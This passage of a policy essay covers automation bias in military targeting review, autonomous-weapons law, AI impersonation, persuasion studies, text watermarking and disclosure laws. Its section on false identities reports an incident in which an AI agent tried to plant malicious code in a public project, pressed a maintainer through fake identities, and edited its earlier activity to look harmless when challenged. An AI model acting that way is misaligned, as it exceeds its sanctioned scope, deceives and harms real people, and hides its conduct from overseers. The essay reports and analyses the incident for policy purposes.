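The participants were not soldiers, and they saw each image only briefly, which made them unsure of themselves. But professionals can also defer heavily. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong.

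| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was good. When the advice was bad, experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong answer more than half the time.

People don't all defer to AI equally, though. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a human or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short course on a new targeting system could therefore make an operator more likely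 to trust it too much than no course would.

These experiments are good evidence that a reviewer may miss errors. But none of them tested trained targeting staff under wartime pressure, so they are weak evidence of how often a particular army's reviewers miss errors.

### Eighty mistakes with a signature

Suppose software nominates N targets, a share e of them wrongly, and a reviewer catches a share c of the errors. Then:

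wrongful approvals = N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets, 10 percent of them wrongly, and a human reviewer catches 20 percent of the errors. The reviewer then signs off on 80 wrong targets (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.80). If the reviewer rejects no correct targets, 980 go forward and 8.2 percent of them are mistakes, compared with 10 percent without review. The 20 percent catch rate is close to that of the least experienced radiologists, although choosing a category for a scan is a different task from rejecting a target.

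| Situation | Nominations | Wrong | Errors caught | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 80 |
| Better reviewer | 1,000 | 10% | 60% | 40 |
| Better software | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 40 |
| Fewer nominations | 100 | 10% | 20% | 8 |
| Better software, many more nominations | 10,000 | 5% | 20% | 400 |

Halving the software's error rate prevents as many mistakes as tripling the share of errors the reviewer catches. But if an army responds to better software by attacking ten times as many targets, it will make five times as many wrongful approvals.

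A second reviewer who also caught 20 percent of mistakes would reduce the 80 mistakes to 64 if the two judged independently. But the second reviewer may defer to the first if they can see the first one's signature.

Real review also takes time. One person spending 20 seconds on each nomination could go through 1,000 in less than six hours. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. A commander who wants the longer review must assign more people or accept fewer targets, and either choice gives up some of the speed the army bought the software for.

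An army could plant false target nominations during exercises and measure how many its reviewers catch. If they caught 20 of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for their catch rate would be about 13 to 29 percent, precise enough to show that the review was failing. This test would be far better evidence of compliance than a log of approvals, which would record the 80 missed errors as completed reviews.

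### The disputed history of Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to generate targets in Gaza. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it after a sample check found it right about 90 percent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

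The army denied this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine independently whether each target met the requirements of international law.

In both accounts, people approved the attacks, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon under either. The dispute is over whether those people exercised judgement. Testimony from six officers with direct experience is serious evidence, but outsiders cannot tell how typical their units were. The army has a strong motive to deny the charge, and its written rules do not show what analysts did under pressure. Records of how long each review took and how many nominations analysts rejected could settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published them.

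### The accountability gap

If one of those 80 mistakes kills a family, the norm requires someone to answer for it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines make this difficult. People are normally responsible for a machine because they control it and can foresee what it will do. A machine that learns from experience can act in ways neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and Matthias thought it unfair to blame them for those actions.

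Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who could be responsible.

- The programmers may have warned that the system could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system is one whose choices they do not determine.
- The commander ordered the mission, but did not order or foresee this attack.
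- The machine made the choice, but nobody can meaningfully punish something that cannot suffer.

Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He found nobody who could be held responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, so he concluded that armies should not use them. His argument depends on the machine being autonomous enough that its choices are its own, and it applies much less well to a missile that follows a fixed rule. It also depends on the premise that a commander who accepts an unpredictable weapon is not to blame for what it does. Many people would disagree and say that releasing such a weapon among civilians is itself wrong.

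Lawyers who deny that there is a responsibility gap often turn to command responsibility. Under this doctrine, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits machines badly because a machine cannot form the intent that a crime requires, so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Prosecutors can instead charge the commander directly for choosing to use the weapon. This works when an officer knows that the weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians, but it is much harder when the officer was merely careless, since war crimes usually require intent or knowledge.

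State responsibility avoids the problem of intent because a state answers for what its armed forces do, and may owe compensation, whether or not any individual was at fault. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability, and punished no officer. A similar settlement could compensate families after a mistake by an autonomous weapon, but it would give individual commanders little reason to be careful.

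Together, the two replies close much of the legal gap for weapons whose behaviour their users understand. They don't resolve the case where an honest commander uses a tested weapon and it fails in a way no one foresaw. The state may then pay, but no person is to blame. People accept that outcome for some mechanical failures, but it is harder to accept when an army could have kept a person in control and chose not to.

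Armies can also close the gap unfairly, by blaming a person who barely controlled the system. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone." The reviewer with 20 seconds per target is one example. A norm that requires only a signature would put more people in that position, so whoever set the pace of review and whoever decided that the software was good enough should also be held responsible. The HALO Act moves in this direction, since it would require the defense secretary to issue rules on accountable individuals and a clear chain of command within 90 days.

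### Legal review before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but reviews weapons under its own policy.

Weapons review is one of the few parts of the norm that already has legal force. But a reviewer assesses a weapon as its makers expect it to behave, and software updates can change its behaviour after approval. A weapon that reliably recognises tanks in a desert may also fail in a town, so one review cannot cover every later use. A state may not regard decision-support software that recommends targets as a weapon, and so may not review it. States rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough they are.

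Pressure for speed adds to these problems. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 asked for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. Hegseth reissued the guidance in November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. A 10-day limit would be reckless for a new system that selects human targets, though it may be enough for a jammer that resembles earlier ones, and weapons aimed at drones threaten fewer people than most.

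### Prohibiting some systems and regulating the rest

The two-tier proposal would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Many governments at the Geneva talks support some form of it, but they disagree about which weapons to prohibit. A narrow version would ban only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, which would add little because the law of war already forbids their use.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a broader version in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, along with those designed or used to attack people. The ICRC would limit the remaining systems in several ways:

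- They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.
- Users would have to restrict the area, duration and scale of each operation.
- Users could not operate them where civilians or civilian objects are present.
- A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

The ICRC's line between targeting people and targeting objects has a weakness, because a weapon that attacks tanks also kills their crews. The rule is still useful because it rules out relying on software for the judgements it makes worst. Telling whether someone is surrendering, wounded or a farmer with a rifle requires context, while a tank has a recognisable shape and civilians don't use them. Armies that use small drones against infantry would lose the most under this rule and have the strongest motive to reject it.

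### Three texts compared

The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 clarified the 2012 policy more than it changed it, according to *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023). The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it bans no autonomous weapon as such. Senior officials must review most proposals for autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

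Because "appropriate levels" has no clear definition, the Pentagon can apply one policy to a missile interceptor and a long-range drone, which need different kinds of supervision, but a breach is very hard to prove. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in drone strikes, and urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

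On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in an order that referred to removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that he feared a hasty revision would weaken the requirements that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area and allow an operator to stop them. Gallego (2026) also warned that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied civilians, and that the United States could lose access to bases abroad as a result. The update was due by 3 September, and the 2023 safeguards may not be permanent.

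Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. The bill would put requirements like the directive's into law.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Red Cross position (2021) | Kelly's bill (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for human control | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Supervision, with timely intervention | "Ultimate human responsibility" |
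| Prohibited weapons | None as a class | Unpredictable systems and those that target people | Unsupervised systems that fail certification |
| Who checks | Senior Pentagon officials | States, under rules the ICRC wants made binding | The Pentagon's director of operational testing |
| Retesting | After changes to the system | Not specified | After major software updates or a new operating environment |
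| Exceptions | Some defensive systems, and waivers | None for weapons in the prohibited tier | Supervised systems that intercept incoming threats |

Kelly's bill is more precise than the directive in several places. It defines its central term as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the context, supervise and stop the system, and ensure that its use is lawful. It requires records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions, and a central record of incidents, including near misses. Operators could report concerns without fear of reprisal. The testing director would have to publish benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together, which could include the rate at which reviewers catch planted errors.

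The bill's qualifications weaken it considerably. The design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and those on supervising and stopping a weapon apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could design a weapon that nobody can recall and then argue that recall was inappropriate for its design. The bill also defines responsibility as an ability, so an army could comply even if its operators never used that ability. Certification covers only systems that can attack without human supervision, which may leave out a swarm that one operator nominally supervises.

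In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added related provisions to its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that they mostly follow a bill by Senators Coons and Reed but include substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee's text would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it relies for testing and certification on an office whose proposed budget the Pentagon had cut by two-thirds. If that office cannot afford the tests, its certification will mean little. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, conclude that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill in mid-November, according to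 Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

The Pentagon is building the organisation that would use these weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the new command's first operations. Under the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities if legislation does not come in time.

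### Whether autonomy could spare civilians

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a norm of human control could lead to more civilian deaths. The United States made this case in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, which described weapons that deactivate themselves when they miss and sensors that show commanders more clearly who is near a target. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that a ban could prevent such gains. A machine feels no fear or anger, and an army can order it to hold fire even if it will be destroyed as a result, which few commanders would ask of a soldier.

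The Vincennes disaster gives this argument some support. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. A machine acting on that data might have held fire, though it might also have fired for some other reason. One case can't establish whether human or machine errors are more common.

The argument from speed is stronger in missile defence. A missile that appears 25 kilometres away and travels at 700 metres a second arrives in about 36 seconds. If ten arrive together, a crew that had to approve each interception separately would have less than four seconds for each. The directive and Kelly's bill both make allowance for missile-defence systems, and a norm meant to protect life should not let a ship's crew die because approval took too long. Attacks on people who pose no immediate threat have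 no comparable deadline.

Critics reply that precision helps only if the target is the right one. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams that "a sole focus on achieving maximum lethality is inherently incompatible with civilian protection", and called for guardrails that assess proportionality and distinguish civilians from combatants (*As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*). Software errors can also spread further than a frightened soldier's mistake at one checkpoint, because a flaw in a recognition program can appear in every copy at once. An enemy who discovers the flaw can trigger it deliberately.

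In principle, an army could test whether autonomy spares civilians by comparing wrongful attacks with and without it in similar conditions. It would have to count the total number of wrongful attacks as well as the rate, since cheaper attacks may become more frequent. Until armies publish such comparisons, the possible benefit is a better reason for research and defensive uses than for removing people from decisions to kill.

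### Police and hospitals

In July 2016, Dallas police used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. Officers chose the target and set off the charge, so people were clearly responsible for the death. San Francisco's governing board voted in November 2022 to let the city's police use robots to kill, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. The law of policing allows intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. That judgement depends on what one person is doing at one moment, so a machine that selects targets by type has even less place in policing than in war.

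Hospitals use software to help decide which patients need urgent care. A clinician can lose control of that decision without approving anything, because the software may never flag a patient who needs it. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, against the records of 27,697 patients at a Michigan hospital system. The program missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all hospital stays. A doctor who relied on it to find sepsis would have missed those patients even after carefully reviewing every alert. A responsible clinician therefore has to keep examining patients the software has not flagged, and the hospital has to give staff enough time to do so.

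## Not letting machines pass as people

The norm against machines passing as people protects everyday decisions, such as whether to trust a caller or believe a video. It combines three duties. The disclosure duty requires an AI system to reveal that it is a machine. The consent duty forbids imitating a particular person without that person's permission. The marking duty requires generated images, sound and text to carry a sign of their origin.

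Meeting one duty does not mean meeting the others. An AI system that opens a call in a cloned voice with "I am an AI assistant" has disclosed what it is, but the person whose voice it copies may never have agreed. Only the marking duty covers a generated photograph of a flood that never happened, because the image does not imitate a person or interact with one.

### Whom the duties bind, and when an exception is honest

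| Duty | Who must act | An honest exception |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company that builds or runs a system that talks to people | A character in a story that the user asked for |
| Consent | Whoever makes or publishes the imitation | Satire that nobody would take for the real person |
| Marking | The company whose system generates the content, and the publisher for visible labels | Spelling corrections and other small edits |

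An exception to disclosure is honest if the audience already knows a machine is involved or has agreed not to be told. Satire qualifies as long as viewers can recognise it, but someone can take a ten-second clip from a parody and repost it as news. A large visible label would spoil many jokes, so a hidden mark that platforms can read is a sensible compromise. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, EU law accepts a label that doesn't hamper enjoyment of the work when a fake is evidently satirical or fictional.

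Research sometimes requires participants not to know whether they are talking to a machine, which is acceptable if they have agreed to take part in such a study. In 2025 it emerged that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had used AI accounts to post more than a thousand comments in a Reddit debating forum, some of them in the voice of invented people such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's members had not agreed to take part, so the research exception should not cover that study.

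### Dennett's case against counterfeit people

In May 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Atlantic* for a much stricter rule. He reasoned that people instinctively treat anything that talks sensibly as a person with beliefs and wishes, that this habit is almost impossible to resist, and that AI now lets anybody exploit it. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".

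Democracy depends on citizens' informed consent. *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (Wadler, 2023) reproduces a passage in which Dennett feared that powerful companies and governments would use counterfeit people to capture citizens' attention and play on their fears. Citizens might then consent to their own subjugation. Dennett wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them on, as they do with counterfeit money. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* adds that he wanted the harshest penalties morality allows, which for him excluded death.

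The comparison with money is the most persuasive part of the argument. A forged banknote harms more than just the person who accepts it, because every shopkeeper then has to check every note. Similarly, if many callers are machines, people will start to distrust the human ones. But the comparison is imperfect, because an invented person can have an honest use, such as being a character in a game, and forged notes have hardly any.

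With Dennett's permission, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained a language model on his writings and mixed its answers to philosophical questions with his own. Experts on his work, asked to pick his real answer from five options, were right only about half the time. A ban on passing off counterfeit people as real would cover most of the harm Dennett feared and still allow this experiment, which a ban on making them could have prevented.

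Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called the essay alarmist. Two other objections matter more for how to write a rule. One is that trying to detect machines could end anonymity. If a website has to keep out undisclosed machines, the simplest way is to make every user prove that they are human, perhaps with an identity document. Dissidents and people hiding from violent partners would suffer most. Placing the duty to disclose on companies that run AI systems avoids this problem, but does nothing about operators who ignore it. Digital credentials could let people prove they are human without revealing their names, though everyone would have to trust the issuer.

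The other objection is that a person who uses a program to publish an opinion is still speaking. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed an early version of California's law on bots partly for this reason, and legislators narrowed the bill. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a separate California law on deceptive election videos. The challenger, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody of Kamala Harris, and the law required a label so large that it would have filled his screen. Both examples are reasons to keep disclosures short and unobtrusive, and to target deception rather than the use of a machine.

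### Five minutes with a stranger

Dennett assumed that counterfeit people could pass for real. Jones and Bergen tested this in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. They analyzed 1,023 games.

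When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang, interrogators picked it as the human over the real person in 73 percent of 254 games (95 percent confidence interval about 67 to 78 percent). Without the persona, they picked it in 36 percent of games, even though it was still instructed to convince them that it was human. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23 percent, which suggests that some interrogators were guessing.

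The persona made the difference, and the business that deploys a model often writes its persona instructions. A disclosure duty that applied only to the developer could fail to cover whoever chose the deception.

Interrogators asked directly whether a witness was human in only 19 percent of games, even though their whole task was to find the human. A rule that requires a machine to answer honestly only when someone sincerely asks would leave many people uninformed, so the machine should disclose at the start of a conversation that it is a machine.

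Five minutes of text between strangers is an easy test for a machine, and a longer conversation might expose it. But Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine, while someone answering a message from an apparent customer has less reason to be suspicious.

### Persuasion without disclosure

A machine that passes as human could do more harm if it is also persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants had agreed to take part, but nobody told them whether their partner was human. The team, mostly from Oxford and AISI, first published the study in June.

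In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more than those who discussed something neutral, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

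In this study, the AI systems' persuasive advantage seems to have come mainly from the number of factual claims they could fit into a conversation, true or not, rather than from passing as human. They replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, which few people could mistake for typing. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, participants rated them as more human-like, but their advantage over coached debaters disappeared.

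Disclosure may therefore do little to prevent persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, though they did not test disclosure themselves. The better reason for disclosure is that it lets people decide whether to have the conversation.

The effects also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation looks less worrying than its immediate result suggests, but the study did not test a machine talking to the same person every week.

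### False identities that nobody requested

Researchers set up the deception in both studies, but AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes deception that nobody had asked for. In late July AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access and with the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

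In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

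AISI had told the agent neither to deceive anyone nor to avoid deception. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by permitted means, and the agent may at times have believed that the people were fictional. The incident shows that such conduct is possible, but most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected effort, so they cannot be used to estimate reliably how common it is.

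It also exposes a gap in rules on how people use AI, because nobody had told the agent to impersonate anyone. A norm on how AI systems behave would bind Anthropic, which trained the model. It should also require AISI to restrict what an agent could send to the outside world, since both organisations controlled part of what happened.

### How a text watermark works

If a machine does not identify itself, someone may still be able to recognise its text by a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a well-known watermarking method in 2023. *Ensemble Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) describes it in terms of green and red lists.

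1. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
2. The software combines a secret key with the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks random and changes as the text goes on.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks the next token as usual. If several words would fit, a green one now wins more often. If only one word fits, the bonus changes little.
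5. Later, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens.

A person who doesn't know the key will use green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens checked, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and g is the number of green tokens found. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number, γT. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains that the number of green tokens in an unmarked text follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin.

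Suppose a text has 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and the detector finds 80 green tokens. An unmarked text of that length would contain 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.12. The surplus of 30 gives z = 30/6.12, or about 4.9. Only about one in 450,000 unmarked texts would contain at least 80 green tokens.

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
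| Marked and unedited | 200 | 80 | 4.9 |
| Same share of green, but shorter | 50 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Half the tokens replaced by a person | 200 | 65 | 2.4 |
| Half replaced, in a longer text | 800 | 260 | 4.9 |

For the short text, chance would produce the result about once in 70 cases. A university that used that result as its cutoff for 10,000 short texts written by people would wrongly flag about 140. The edited rows slightly overstate how detectable the mark is, because replacing a word also changes the lists for the tokens after it. A larger bonus makes the mark easier to detect but the writing worse.

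Anthropic uses a related method, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It uses the key to make choices that would otherwise be made with a random number, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The company reports no effect on quality and a negligible effect on speed. Facts, arithmetic and most computer code leave few free choices, so they carry less of the watermark.

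A detected mark also does not prove that an AI wrote the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a marked text may be a person's work that Claude translated or summarised. So a school should not punish a student on the basis of a mark alone.

### Signed records, and what both methods miss

Images and other files can carry a signed provenance record. The software that makes a file describes how it did so, computes a digital fingerprint of the contents, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. Many companies and camera makers use C2PA, an open standard for these records. The record is stored separately from the image data, so taking a screenshot or changing the format can remove it. A valid signature proves only where a file came from, so a real photograph can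 still carry a false caption.

Both methods depend on the cooperation of whoever makes or runs the model. A watermark exists only if the software that picks the words puts it there, and a detector finds only marks made with a key it holds. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers control that software, so they can leave the watermark out. A signed record exists only if someone chooses to sign. A missing mark is therefore not evidence that a person made something. If the public comes to think it is, widespread marking by honest companies could help dishonest ones pass off unmarked machine output as human work.

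Outsiders also struggle to check whether a company has kept its promise to add watermarks. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1 without the key. Ten versions of a published test found nothing, although the test worked on a model he had watermarked himself. A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable that two unmarked Claude models lacked. But Fable had refused 44 percent of the requests, and the refusals were concentrated in certain parts of the test, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. An unmarked model from another developer later showed a pattern of about the same size.

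Proving compliance therefore requires the maker's own detector. In early December 2026, Anthropic offered a free public tool for files but limited its text detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and some businesses. Someone outside those groups who receives a suspicious message still can't check it. Opening the text detector to everyone would help, but it would also let a deceiver edit a text until the detector no longer found the mark.

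### The laws in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect on 27 July gave companies extra time to mark the output of systems already on the market, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* explains. That period ended on 2 December, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026).

| | EU, Article 50 | China | California |
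|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Providers of systems that talk to people, unless it is obvious | Providers of human-like services | Companion chatbots that could mislead a reasonable person, and bots that deceive people about a sale or a vote |
| Imitation of a real person | A visible label, with no requirement of consent | Consent before editing someone's face or voice | Consent for use in advertising and for many replicas of dead celebrities |
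| Marking | Images, audio, video and text | Visible labels and hidden metadata for all four | Images, audio and video from large providers, but not text |
| Main dates | 2 August and 2 December 2026 | January 2023, September 2025 and July 2026 | July 2019, January 2026 and August 2026 |

The EU's exception for obvious machines needs to be read narrowly, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators could not reliably identify a machine when they were looking for one. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the example of a telephone hotline that identifies itself as AI at the start of a call and repeats the notice during long calls. Publishers must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

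The EU's rule on fake images, audio and video applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Greenberg Traurig (2026) reports that under the draft guidelines, even a realistic picture of an invented person counts as a deepfake. California's 2019 bot law, by contrast, applies only to someone who intends to mislead. The EU rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to prove a motive, but it also burdens more work that is harmless.

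China places more duties on platforms. They must check uploaded files for hidden labels and warn viewers about content that appears to be generated. Users may ask a provider for a file without a visible label, but the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months. These records make both deception and anonymous speakers easier to trace, in a country that punishes dissent. China's rules on human-like services, which cover systems that simulate a personality and build an emotional bond, took effect on 15 July 2026. Their December 2025 draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use. California requires companion chatbot operators to give a similar reminder every three hours to users they know are children.

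Nobody has settled who should mark the output of open models. According to the law firm William Fry, the EU places the duty on whoever provides the finished system, while the Commission only encourages makers of the underlying models to build in marking. The Mondaq summary of the draft guidelines says free and open-source systems get no exemption, but a regulator will still find it hard to identify a private user who runs an unmarked model.

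### Why this norm became law faster

Companies give up very little by disclosing AI. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that Article 50 requires transparency about AI rather than restricting it. A company can add a notice or a watermark and keep selling the same model, whereas the norm on evaluation could block a release. The European Commission says about 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking by the end of July.

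Lawmakers could also build on long-established law on fraud, consumer protection and rights over one's own image, whereas no ordinary statute describes a model that helps a novice grow a virus. Voters understand the harm too, because many have received a fake call or seen a fake video.

Rivalry between states matters less for impersonation than for weapons. An army that gives up autonomous weapons may fear an enemy that keeps them, but a country gains no comparable advantage from letting its chatbots pose as people. Governments can also adopt similar rules for different reasons. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) emphasises protection from deception and manipulation, while China's government also wants to control what circulates online.

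Low cost is probably the main reason, and it also limits what the laws achieve. The laws have advanced furthest on disclosure and marking, which leave the product itself unchanged. Consent rules are patchier, and Article 50 allows a labelled imitation of someone who never agreed to it. Schwab and colleagues found few rules aimed specifically at human impersonation in their survey. None of the three legal systems compared here has adopted the general ban that Dennett wanted.

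## What earlier norms achieved before or without a treaty

Rules against impersonation probably became law quickly because they cost companies little. Older norms on biological weapons, genetic engineering, cyberattacks and the destruction of satellites have longer records against which to test that explanation.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whether or not other countries did the same. The military would destroy its stocks and limit its biological research to defence, such as work on vaccines. The announcement left it unclear whether it covered toxins, since living things produce them but they act like chemical weapons. Nixon added them in February 1970.

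Nixon also endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty, and states agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, an unusually quick progression from a unilateral step to a treaty. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, and nearly 190 states have joined.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and it lets states keep dangerous microbes for protective or peaceful purposes. The same equipment can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992. Two years later, Matthew Meselson and colleagues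 showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the site.

Former Soviet officials have said that their leaders assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact stopped, but without inspections it had no reliable way to prove it.

### The pause in genetic engineering

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described two kinds of experiment clearly enough that any biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was one of them. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would insert DNA from tumour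 viruses or other animal viruses.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the precautions into guidelines in June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants.

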